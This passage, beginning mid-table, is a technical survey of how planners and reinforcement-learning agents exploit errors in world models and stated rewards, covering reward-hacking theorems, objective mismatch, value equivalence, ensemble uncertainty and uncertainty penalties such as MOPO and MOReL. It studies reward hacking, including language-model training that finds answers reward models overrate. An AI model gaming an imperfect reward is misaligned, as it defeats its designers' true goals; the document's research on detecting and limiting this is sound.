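|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone beats bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom beat kitchen alone |

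Roughly, the designers can leave out details if those details together don't outweigh any single detail they keep. The designers can't easily tell in advance which simplifications pass, since the last two rows differ only in the value of the kitchen.

Even the safe rows become unsafe if the robot can act at random. In the first row, suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. Its true value is 1.5, but the stated reward gives it 0.5. A policy that cleans only the bedroom is worth 1 under both the true and stated rewards, so the worse policy scores higher under the stated reward.

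Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens generally. Let the *visit count* *F*(*s*, *a*) be the expected number of times a policy takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is then

*J* = Σ *R*(*s*, *a*) · *F*(*s*, *a*),

a weighted sum in which the rewards are the weights. If policies can vary a little in every direction, some small change will raise one weighted sum and lower the other, unless the two rewards rank all policies alike or one of them gives every policy the same value. This matches the exploitability theorem for world models, which includes the result on rewards as a special case.

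The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it also counts policies that do badly on the stated reward but very well on the true one. Training would rarely find such policies. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. A hackable reward also doesn't always lead to hacking. In an experiment they cite by Pan and colleagues, optimizing an imperfect reward led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings. In some cases of hacking, the true reward at first rose along with the stated one and then suddenly collapsed, so early success is weak evidence that a reward is safe.

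Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". They recommend using these rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and validating the policy before deploying it.

### Rewriting a model error as a reward error

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step that the cup is at its mark, with an effective horizon of 10 steps. In reality, always pushing slowly is worth 8 and always pushing fast is worth 6, but the robot's world model ranks the fast policy higher. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any such reversal can be rewritten as reward hacking. The construction keeps the true environment and replaces the faulty model with a faulty reward:

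*R*′(*s*, *a*) = *F*(*s*, *a*) for the wrongly preferred policy − *F*(*s*, *a*) for the better one,

where both visit counts come from the true environment. In the example:

| Cup and action | Visits, slow policy | Visits, fast policy | New reward *R*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the mark, slow push | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| Elsewhere, slow push | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| At the mark, fast push | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Elsewhere, fast push | 0 | 4 | +4 |

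Under the new reward, the slow policy is worth 8 × (−8) + 2 × (−2) = −68, and the fast policy is worth 6 × 6 + 4 × 4 = 52. The difference is 120, which is the sum of the squares of the four new rewards. For any reversed pair, the new reward always makes the wrong policy worth more than the other by the sum of the squared differences in visits. That sum is positive whenever the visit counts differ, and they must differ if the policies have different true values.

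This construction relabels the error without explaining it. Calculating the visit counts requires the true dynamics, and the new reward, which favors fast pushes, reproduces only one of the model's reversals. The real robot is still rewarded for getting the cup to the mark, so correcting the model would restore the right ranking.

A wrong objective can't always be translated into a wrong model. Suppose the designers intend to give 1 point for each slow push but mistakenly reward fast pushes instead. Over the same horizon, always pushing slowly earns 10 points under the intended reward and 0 under the stated one, while always pushing fast earns 0 under the intended reward and 10 under the stated one. No error about the cup's motion could cause this reversal, because neither reward depends on where the cup is. Under the intended reward, the slow policy scores 10 and the fast policy scores 0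 whichever world model is used.

This counterexample works only for policies that ignore the state. If a policy pushes slowly near the table's edge and fast elsewhere, the number of slow pushes depends on where the cup goes, so a wrong model can predict that number incorrectly.

### Short lists of policies

Designers might hope to avoid both faults by choosing from a short list of policies. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues prove that a safe substitute for the true reward exists for any finite list. The substitute never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies, and it doesn't rate all policies the same. It differs from the true reward by tying some policies that the true reward ranks differently, or by ranking differently some that the true reward ties.

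The proof gradually changes the true reward until it would reverse the order of some pair of policies. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, and at the first tie the reward no longer distinguishes some policies but has not reversed any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, the visit counts always lie on one line, and the first tie would make the reward the same for both policies and therefore useless.

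The theorem guarantees that a safe substitute exists, but the designers may not choose it. The cleaning robot has only eight policies if it doesn't act at random, but two of the four stated rewards in the table still reverse the order of a pair of policies.

The same proof fails for world models. Designers can set rewards to any numbers, but a model's probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1, so a tie may be impossible. In the three-policy example from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, every model ranks the policies in their true order, so no two can tie. No model can simplify that ranking safely, but none can reverse it either. The example rules out a general guarantee that a safe simplification exists, but it doesn't show that short lists are especially risky. Reversals are possible in other lists, such as the slow and fast pushes above.

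### Accurate models that support poor decisions

The usual way of training a world model doesn't use the reward at all. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe two separate optimizations. Engineers first choose the model's parameters θ to maximize

Σ log *p*_θ(*s*′ | *s*, *a*),

the *log-likelihood*, which is high when the model gives high probability to the next states that really occurred. A planner then uses the model to choose actions with the highest predicted reward. The first step treats errors alike whether or not they affect the second.

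Suppose one model's predictions of the pushed cup's position are off by 1 cm everywhere. Another model's are perfect except near the table's edge, where they are off by 10 cm. If 0.5% of the data come from the edge, the second model has half the mean squared error (0.5 cm² compared with 1 cm²). But a planner that uses it is more likely to push the cup off the table.

Lambert and colleagues compared likelihood and reward for 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. When they measured likelihood on recordings of expert behaviour, models with higher likelihood tended to yield more reward. They found no clear trend on data that covered the whole range of states. When they trained cart models on such broad data, reward and accuracy on held-out data peaked at very different points in training.

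They then tried to make one model worse for control without making it less accurate. Starting from a cart model that earned a reward of 176, they adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. They searched for changes that lowered the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood fell. The reward dropped to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. This shows that such models exist and that likelihood alone can't rule them out. It doesn't show that ordinary training often produces them, because the search was designed to find a bad model.

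As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data close to the best path through the task. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys later remedies and reports that predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the chosen actions.

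*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the mismatch as often acceptable when an agent has a single task, because the model can specialize in the states that the agent's policy visits. The mismatch becomes critical when the environment changes, because the agent then needs accurate predictions for a new set of states.

### Leaving things out without changing the plan

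Accurate models can lead to bad decisions, and inaccurate ones don't always do so. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the second point, which is the main objection to inferring bad decisions from a model's being lossy.

Let *v* be a function that assigns a value to each state. A planner can estimate what a state *s* is worth under policy π by looking one step ahead:

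(*T*_π *v*)(*s*) = E[*r* + γ*v*(*s*′)],

where *r* is the next reward and *s*′ the next state. This calculation is called a *Bellman update*. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions *v*, if they produce the same updates for all of them. A planner that uses only those policies and functions can't tell the models apart.

For example, a model that doesn't track which way a cup's handle points is lossy, because it can't predict the handle's final position. But if the handle affects neither the cup's motion nor the reward, the model still scores every plan correctly.

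Whether a lossy model is exploitable can depend on the reward. Suppose a push moves the cup either 10 cm or not at all, with equal probability, and the model predicts the average, 5 cm. If the target is 5 cm away, the model overrates the push, because the cup never moves 5 cm. But if the reward is the distance the cup travels, the model values the push correctly, because the push is worth 5 on average.

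Adding policies or functions to the list leaves fewer value-equivalent models. In a problem with 10 states, 2 actions and known rewards, a model consists of 200 probabilities, and 180 of them can vary freely because each set of 10 must add up to 1. If the model has to give correct updates for both actions and 3 independent functions, at most 140 can still vary. With 10 independent functions, only the true model remains.

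Grimm and colleagues also prove that the model with the highest likelihood may not be value equivalent, even when a value-equivalent model is available. In tests on three simple tasks, they limited the models' capacity and trained them on data from random actions. Models trained for value equivalence, which don't have to use capacity on irrelevant details, largely outperformed those trained for likelihood, especially under the tightest limits.

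Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, drop the requirement that single updates match and ask only that the model give each policy its correct long-term value. Many models can meet this requirement even when it covers all policies, and the best policy in any of them is also best in reality. Such models can predict anything about variables that don't affect the values. The paper also shows that MuZero's training can be understood as reducing an upper limit on the error in these values, which may help explain why MuZero plays well with a model that omits so much.

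This guarantee doesn't contradict the exploitability theorem, which applies only to models that rank some policies wrongly. But Grimm and colleagues show that it can fail if the requirement omits even one policy, when that policy is the only optimal one. A learned model matches the true values only approximately, and mostly for policies similar to those in its data. Value equivalence doesn't protect a planner that searches beyond those policies, and a new reward may depend on what the model left out.

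### What competence at many goals requires

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) holds that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. For an agent with many purposes, that may be almost everything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*.

They assume an environment with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can observe every state and can reach each one from any other. It receives a goal and acts without randomness. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

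The agent's choices then reveal the probability *P* of every transition with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose the agent has to choose between making a cup tip over at most *k* times in the next 100 pushes of a certain kind and making it tip more than *k* times. Its first action shows which option it has chosen. A competent agent picks the more likely one, so if it switches options when *k* is about 10, the chance of tipping must be about 10%.

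For δ = 0.1, the formula gives:

| True probability | Subgoals | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.0075 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.0015 |

In the third row, the error can exceed the probability itself, so an agent could handle goals with 100 subgoals while treating a 1% chance of a fall as zero. Richens and colleagues point out that agents with limited horizons or imperfect success don't have to learn rare transitions. We can therefore tell in advance where a competent agent's model may still be wrong, but not in which direction.

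The theorem also does not apply to an agent that cares only about the next step, which can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), another version of the paper, adds that the agent need not know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. The proof shows that the policy contains information about the probabilities, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

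In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, and this error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and can't observe the whole state, if δ is below one half. Its goals still refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it doesn't need to know the underlying world. It could be fully competent at every such goal and still have a world model that lacks a hidden variable, such as a block's off-centre weight.

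Cifuentes also notes that the goals in the proof depend on the world only through a single transition probability. Few people would ask a household robot to bet on how often a cup tips over, so competence at ordinary chores may require much less knowledge. Richens and colleagues expect other sets of simple tasks to be enough too, but leave finding them to future work.

The theorem and value equivalence are compatible. A model can discard a lot of information if it has to support only one goal, but less with each goal added. A lossy model that works well for a robot with one job may therefore fail when the robot's owner gives it another.

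### A usable model with a poorly chosen score

A planner can also fail because it scores its plans badly, even when the world model is good enough and the designers have the right goal in mind. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Vesessook and Yang examined models similar to LeWorldModel. The planner searches for a good sequence of *H* actions, carries out only the first *K*, and then plans again.

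A common method scores each plan by its predicted state after all *H* steps, but the robot may never reach that state because it replans after *K* steps. Suppose *H* is 20 and *K* is 5. A plan that waits for 15 steps and reaches the goal in the last 5 scores as well as one that sets off at once. If the planner chooses to wait each time it replans, the robot never arrives, even if every prediction is correct.

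Changing the objective to score the predicted state after *K* steps fixed the problem on two tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and moving between two rooms. Summing a cost over every step largely fixed it on a broader set of tasks. An engineer who saw only the original failures might have blamed the world model and needlessly retrained it.

Better timing was not enough for a deceptive navigation task with a distant door. Scoring plans only by closeness to the goal can favor bad plans there, because the route to the door may first lead away from the goal. The best method that gave each plan a single score succeeded 26.5% of the time, while methods that set intermediate waypoints and used a separate controller to reach them succeeded 78.8% to 92.7% of the time.

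This failure is closer to a wrong objective than to a wrong model under Skalse and colleagues' definition, because the planner's score ranks plans differently from the designers' goal. The large gain shows that the learned representation was usable, but it doesn't show that the world model's predictions produced the gain. A simple method that retrieves the nearest recorded example was also competitive, so much of the improvement may have come from looking up suitable routes in the data.

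## Whether errors can be detected and corrected in advance

Predictable errors ought to disappear, because someone who knows the direction of an error can correct for it. If a model's errors on heavy cups (true value minus prediction) have mean *b* and variance σ², adding *b* to every prediction for a heavy cup lowers the mean squared error from σ² + *b*² to σ².

In practice an engineer has to estimate *b* from test pushes. With *n* pushes the estimate has a variance of σ²/*n*, so the corrected model has a mean squared error of σ² + σ²/*n*. On average, the correction helps only if *n* is larger than σ²/*b*². If σ is 4 cm and *b* is 1 cm, that takes more than 16 pushes.

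Corrections of this kind have worked. One new DFT calculation removed most of the average softening for one compound, and a regression on past forecasts widened a weather ensemble that had been too narrow. But someone has to notice the pattern and have data from the conditions where it occurs, and the correction must not create new errors for a planner to find.

A correction can also make a score more accurate without improving the decision. An engineer who subtracts the expected overestimate from the winning plan's score gets a better forecast of the result, but the planner still carries out the same plan.

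### Tests that never reach the error

The weather models trained without strong cyclones did well in ordinary tests, which gave no warning of their main fault. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, calculated how likely such a miss is. In this study, a language model writes a world model as a computer program, and the program passes if it reproduces a sample of recorded movements. If a random test run has a chance *r* of including some critical event, the chance that *N* independent runs all miss it is

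(1 − *r*)ᴺ.

One of the test worlds is a cart on a track, with a small reward on the left and a larger one behind a wall on the right. Depending on where the wall stands, between 0.24% and 31.7% of random runs hit it. At 0.24%, 100 runs have a 79% chance of all missing the wall, and an engineer would need about 1,250 runs for a 95% chance of at least one hit.

A program that leaves out the wall can be exactly right everywhere else, so it passes the test. But a planner that uses it drives towards the larger reward, gets stuck at the wall in every episode, and loses nearly all the reward it could have earned. On the cart task and a similar pendulum task, every sample without the critical event produced a program that passed the test and that the planner then exploited. The test could provide guarantees about the program for only about 2% of the states the planner queried.

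Seeing the event was sometimes enough for a language model to fix the program. On the cart and pendulum tasks, models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, which newer models have since replaced, wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts when the sample included the event. In another world, an object froze when it entered a patch of a two-dimensional plane. None of 156 attempts recovered the patch, and most often the language model wrote a threshold on one coordinate instead.

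The language model sometimes failed even when the data were sufficient. In one version, a three-line least-squares fit recovered the circular patch from every sample, while the language model recovered it from none. When Aguilar Martín supplied the patch's shape and location, the language model inferred the one missing constant in all 20 trials, which suggests that it had failed to find what kind of rule to fit.

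### Data collected by a biased model

Even a known error is hard to correct if the biased model is used to choose the new data. Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, tested this with MACE-MP-0b, a close relative of the softened potential MACE-MP-0. The model was trained on solid crystals, and they applied it to a liquid mixture of choline chloride and citric acid with dissolved lithium and cobalt.

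Wong and Yang compared two ways of fine-tuning the potential, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. In what they call the naive method, they ran five simulations with the original potential from different starting points, calculated DFT energies and forces for up to 50 arrangements from these simulations, and trained the potential on the results. In the iterative method, they ran one simulation with the original potential, fine-tuned the potential on about ten arrangements, and used the improved potential to continue the simulation from where it had stopped. They repeated this until they had five fine-tuned potentials. Both methods used the same amount of simulation and the same number of DFT results.

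The original potential had a typical energy error of 21.2 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom on 22 separate test arrangements. After fine-tuning, the errors were:

| Arrangements used | Naive method (meV per atom) | Iterative method (meV per atom) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| 21 | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| 31 | 11.4 | 6.8 |
| 40 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 10.2 | 5.8 |

The first ten arrangements halved the error, but more data from the original potential didn't lower it further. In the potentials' own simulations, the iterative method reduced the error to 4–5 meV, while the naive method again stayed at about 10 meV or more.

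The DFT results were equally accurate in both cases, but they described different arrangements. The original potential makes bonds too flexible, so the distances between oxygen and hydrogen atoms vary too much in its simulations. After one round of fine-tuning, the simulated bonds tightened, and the next DFT results came from arrangements closer to those in the real liquid. The naive method started from five different arrangements and the iterative method from only one, so more varied starting points can't explain the iterative method's advantage. A test on a solution in water gave a similar result, although both tests used the same potential.

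The remaining errors mostly had the same sign. In the simulations, energies were about 11 meV per atom too low with the naive method and 5 meV too low with the iterative one. Adding a constant would correct the average energy but leave the forces unchanged.

In an 8-nanosecond simulation, the final naive potential produced false reactions in which hydrogen atoms moved from oxygen to chlorine, while the final iterative potential broke no bonds. Average force errors were about the same for both, so a chemist could not have predicted the false reactions from them.

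The iterative method introduced a new error. Its potentials underestimated the forces on chlorine atoms in a cluster with lithium and cobalt. This cluster lasted 7 nanoseconds in the simulation but never appeared in the training data, and the naive potentials were more accurate for it. Wong and Yang suggest combining several independent starting points with at least two rounds of fine-tuning. Retraining a robot's model on failed grasps could also introduce new errors.

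### Distance from the training data

Wong and Yang also tested a warning signal that needs no new DFT calculations. They describe each atom's surroundings with a long list of numbers. A standard method, principal component analysis, finds the few combinations of these numbers that account for most of the variation in the training data. They keep five combinations, use them to rebuild the list for a new atom, and add up the squared differences:

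*Q* = Σ (*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ)²,

where *x*ⱼ is an original number and *x̂*ⱼ the rebuilt one. A large *Q* means that the patterns in the training data don't fit the atom's surroundings.

Suppose each list has two numbers, which are always equal in the training data, so one combination describes both. A new atom with the numbers 3 and 3 has a *Q* of 0. One with 3 and 1 is reconstructed as 2 and 2, so its *Q* is 2. But an atom with 100 and 100 also has a *Q* of 0, even if no training value was above 5. *Q* therefore detects values that break a pattern in the training data but can miss extreme values that follow it.

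In one of the false reactions, the energy didn't change noticeably, but the hydrogen atom's *Q* rose by more than two standard deviations as the atom moved to the chlorine. The atom then attached to a different oxygen. This was also unphysical, but *Q* fell because the training data contained similar surroundings. Wong and Yang stress that *Q* only detects outliers and doesn't measure whether a simulation is physically correct.

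### Ensembles that agree on a wrong answer

The most common warning signal is disagreement within an ensemble. Engineers train several models from different random starting weights or on different samples of the data, then treat the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty.

The spread of an ensemble's predictions reflects only the errors that differ between models. Suppose each model's errors average zero with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The expected variance within the ensemble is then (1 − ρ)σ². The average prediction of a very large ensemble still has an error variance of ρσ², because averaging can't remove an error that all the models share.

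*On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (2023) measured this correlation for 30 potentials on 1,000 arrangements of a liquid and found ρ = 0.85. At that value, the typical spread is 39% of σ and the typical error of the average is 92% of σ, or 2.4 times the spread. Training on different sets of 5,000 arrangements, drawn from one pool of 25,000, didn't lower the correlation, which was 0.88.

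Multiplying every spread by 2.4 would not solve the problem, because the ratio of error to spread varies from case to case. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained four potentials on the same data and tested them on 3.76 million molecules. The rank correlation between spread and error was only 0.229. They then labelled the half of the molecules with the larger spread unreliable and the rest reliable, and 57.6% of the labels were correct. Labelling every prediction reliable would have been correct 60% of the time. A fairer comparison is with labelling a random half unreliable, which would have been correct 50% of the time.

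Mehdi and colleagues got better results with a small classifier that uses a single potential's internal description of each atom. It labelled 71.6% of the molecules correctly, and 93.2% of the quarter for which its confidence was highest. They trained it on molecules whose errors were already known, so it may fail on kinds of molecule missing from the training data.

The models in an ensemble can agree closely and still be wrong outside their training range. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used ensembles of 100 models, built in four ways, to predict the energy of carbon crystals stretched or compressed by up to 10%. For diamond, most of the energies calculated with density functional theory fell outside the predicted range. As the diamond stretched, its predicted energy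 levelled off instead of rising, yet the models' predictions still differed little. In many of the tests, the spread of the predictions stopped growing or shrank as the error grew.

The training data included diamond, but a plot of the atoms' surroundings showed almost no overlap between those data and the test crystals. In this case, distance from the training data signaled a risk of error that disagreement did not.

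### Error bounds based on past errors

Engineers can calibrate the spread of an ensemble's predictions against errors they have already measured, rather than using the raw spread. Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics* on 302 atomic arrangements from a simulation of one water molecule. For each arrangement, they used a rule to determine whether to accept the forces predicted by an ensemble of four models or to run a DFT calculation and train the ensemble on the result. The calibrated rule multiplied the spread by a factor based on past errors. The largest force error allowed on any atom was 0.25 eV per ångström.

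| Rule | DFT calculations | Arrangements accepted | Accepted with too large an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the raw spread | 72 | 230 | 70 |
| DFT for every fourth arrangement | 76 | 226 | 21 |
| Calibrated bound | 75 | 227 | 0 |
| Stricter limit on the raw spread | 112 | 190 | 0 |

With about the same amount of computation, the raw spread did worse than a fixed schedule that ignored uncertainty. The calibrated bound produced no errors, but it was tested on only one small molecule.

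Kang and colleagues also recommend checking some of the accepted predictions at random. If 5% of them were over the limit, 60 independent checks would all miss the problem only 4.6% of the time, by the formula used for the hidden wall. Because random checks don't depend on the uncertainty estimate, they can reveal errors that all the models share, but they are a poor way to find very rare errors.

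Researchers can sometimes predict the error itself. In a simulated battery interface of 474 atoms, Kang and colleagues used DFT to correct the surrogate's forces at a starting arrangement. They then shifted the atoms slightly in their direction of motion, measured how the force error changed, and used this to predict how much energy the faulty forces would wrongly add or remove over the next femtosecond. They fixed the predictions before calculating the true values, and all 24 were within 4.6%. However, each prediction requires extra DFT calculations and covers only one femtosecond, while a nanosecond simulation lasts a million femtoseconds.

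Calibrated ranges can be accurate on average. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) built an ensemble of models to account for error that arises when a model's mathematical form can't fit the data exactly. The range covered by 500 of these models missed the true energy in 2.1% of cases and the true force in 3.3%. But a low average miss rate can hide a class of cases where the range always fails. If heavy cups make up 2% of the tests, a range that is wrong for every heavy cup and right for everything else misses only 2% of the time. A planner that tends to select heavy cups would encounter the error every time it selected one.

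### Penalties for uncertain plans

A planner can also take uncertainty into account without correcting the model, by lowering the score of any plan that depends on doubtful predictions. Two papers introduced well-known versions of this in 2020, for agents that have to learn from a fixed set of recordings. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proceed as follows:

1. Train several world models on the recordings.
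2. For each state and action, calculate an uncertainty *u*, the largest standard deviation that any of the models predicts.
3. Replace the reward *r* with *r* − λ*u*, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Run short rollouts from recorded states and train the policy on the reduced rewards.

Suppose a robot's recordings contain many slow pushes and few fast ones. With λ = 1, the totals for two plans might be:

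| Plan | Predicted reward | Uncertainty | Score after the penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow push | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Fast push | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Without the penalty, the planner chooses the fast push and gets 6 instead of the predicted 10. With the penalty, it chooses the slow push and gets 7.5. If λ is below 0.5, the planner still chooses the fast push.

The penalty gives a guarantee if λ*u* is never smaller than the effect of the model's error on the score. No plan is then worth less than its reduced score, and no reduced score is more than 2λ*u* below the plan's true reward. Since the planner picks the highest reduced score,

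true reward of the chosen plan ≥ true reward of any other plan − 2λ*u* of that other plan.

A good plan that the recordings cover well sets a minimum for how good the result will be. The proof assumes that *u* never understates the model's error, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their practical estimate of *u* "lacks theoretical guarantees".

"MOPO: Model-based Offline Policy Optimization" tests a penalty that lowers the reward where the world model's predictions are uncertain. It compares this method with the short-rollout method of Janner and colleagues, which has no penalty. The penalty gave a higher average score on 11 of 12 standard sets of recordings from simulated robots, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On the other set, it lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7. The benefit was largest when the task differed from the recorded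 one. When policies were trained to run at an angle of 30 degrees using recordings of a four-legged robot running straight ahead, the average return was 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) used a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. If the predictions of any two of its four models differ by more than a set amount, the rollout moves to a halt state with a large negative reward. Without this safeguard, true performance on three of four simulated robots could fall after a few hundred rounds of training, a sign that the policy was exploiting the model. With it, true performance rose almost steadily, and the score inside the model never substantially exceeded the true score.

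### Later methods

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applied MOPO's penalty to ANYmal D, a four-legged walking robot, using the disagreement among five predictors as the uncertainty. With the penalty weight λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the model but failed on the true dynamics, where the robot often collided with things or couldn't walk. With λ at 2 or above, the policies became too cautious. An intermediate value worked, and the physical robot could walk using a policy trained only on recordings. Choosing the setting by reward inside the model would have given the wrong one, as it did in the learned Doom game.

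*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses disagreement in two ways. During exploration, the agent earns extra reward for visiting states where small predictors disagree, so it collects data where the model is weak. During policy training, the method discards rollouts that contain too many unusually uncertain states. In a driving simulator, this raised the average reward from 375, for the DreamerV3 agent it builds on, to 476. The car also drove further, 502 metres compared with 391, but its crash intensity rose from 2,449 to 3,064.

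### Exploiting the uncertainty estimate

A planner that penalizes uncertainty still searches for high scores, so it can also exploit errors in the uncertainty estimate. Suppose the robot has a third plan with a predicted reward of 12, an uncertainty of 1 and a true reward of 3. Its score after the penalty is 11, so the planner prefers it to both pushes. The penalty removes overestimated plans only when their estimated uncertainty is high. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make penalty methods perform worse.

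Averaging an ensemble's predictions gives some protection against overestimating a plan's value. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) compared a planner that used one prediction of motion and one of long-term value with a planner that averaged four predictions of motion and two of long-term value. The first planner's estimated advantage over the agent's usual policy was very large. The averaging planner's estimate was smaller and agreed better with the simulator.

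But an average can still hide a large error in one model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes this for language models trained on the average score of several reward models, where training finds answers that only some of the reward models overrate. A penalty for disagreement between the reward models would lower the scores of those answers. It would not affect answers that every reward model overrates, so training would shift towards errors that the models share.

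The optimizer's curse illustrates the size of this problem. A single model overestimates the highest-scoring of 100 equally good plans by an average of 2.51σ. Averaging five models with independent errors would reduce this to 1.12σ. If the errors were as strongly correlated as those of the 30 potentials, even an unlimited number of models would reduce it only to 2.31σ.

Uncertainty estimates can still be good enough in practice. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a stronger penalty prevented the failures, so the estimate must have been high at least where the robot's model was badly wrong.

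### The cost of caution

A penalty also rules out good plans that the data don't cover. If the fast push in the example were really worth 9.5, its score after the penalty would still be 5, and the robot would lose 2 points by choosing the slow push. It would also never collect the data that could show the mistake.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares two agents that choose between two slot machines. The training recordings cover only one machine, which pays out half the time. An agent penalized strongly enough for actions missing from the recordings always plays that machine, whatever the other one pays. The paper's agent trains on many possible worlds that fit the recordings, so it learns to try the unknown machine and then keep playing whichever machine pays more.

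Suppose ten tries are enough to tell which machine is better. Over 100 plays, the cautious agent wins about 50 times. The exploring agent wins about 90 times if the unknown machine pays out 90% of the time, and about 46 times if it pays out 10% of the time. Exploring therefore risks about 4 wins for a possible gain of about 40. The trade-off would be different if one bad try could break the robot.

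Ni and colleagues' agent uses uncertainty to decide when to stop a rollout, rather than to reduce the reward. Its rollouts often last 64 to 512 steps, far longer than the 1 to 15 steps that worked best for Janner and colleagues on Hopper. On 33 sets of recordings, the agent performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and set new records on 7 of them.

Long rollouts helped because a rollout's score combines the predicted rewards with an estimate of the rewards after the last step, and without a penalty this estimate tends to be much too high. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate is weighted at 95% after 5 steps but only 13% after 200. Longer rollouts therefore rely more on the world model and less on the inflated estimate, which helps only while the model remains accurate. On the more realistic tasks, the agent did best with recordings of poor behaviour, or of mediocre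 behaviour that covered a moderate range of situations, where imitating the recordings leaves the most room for improvement.
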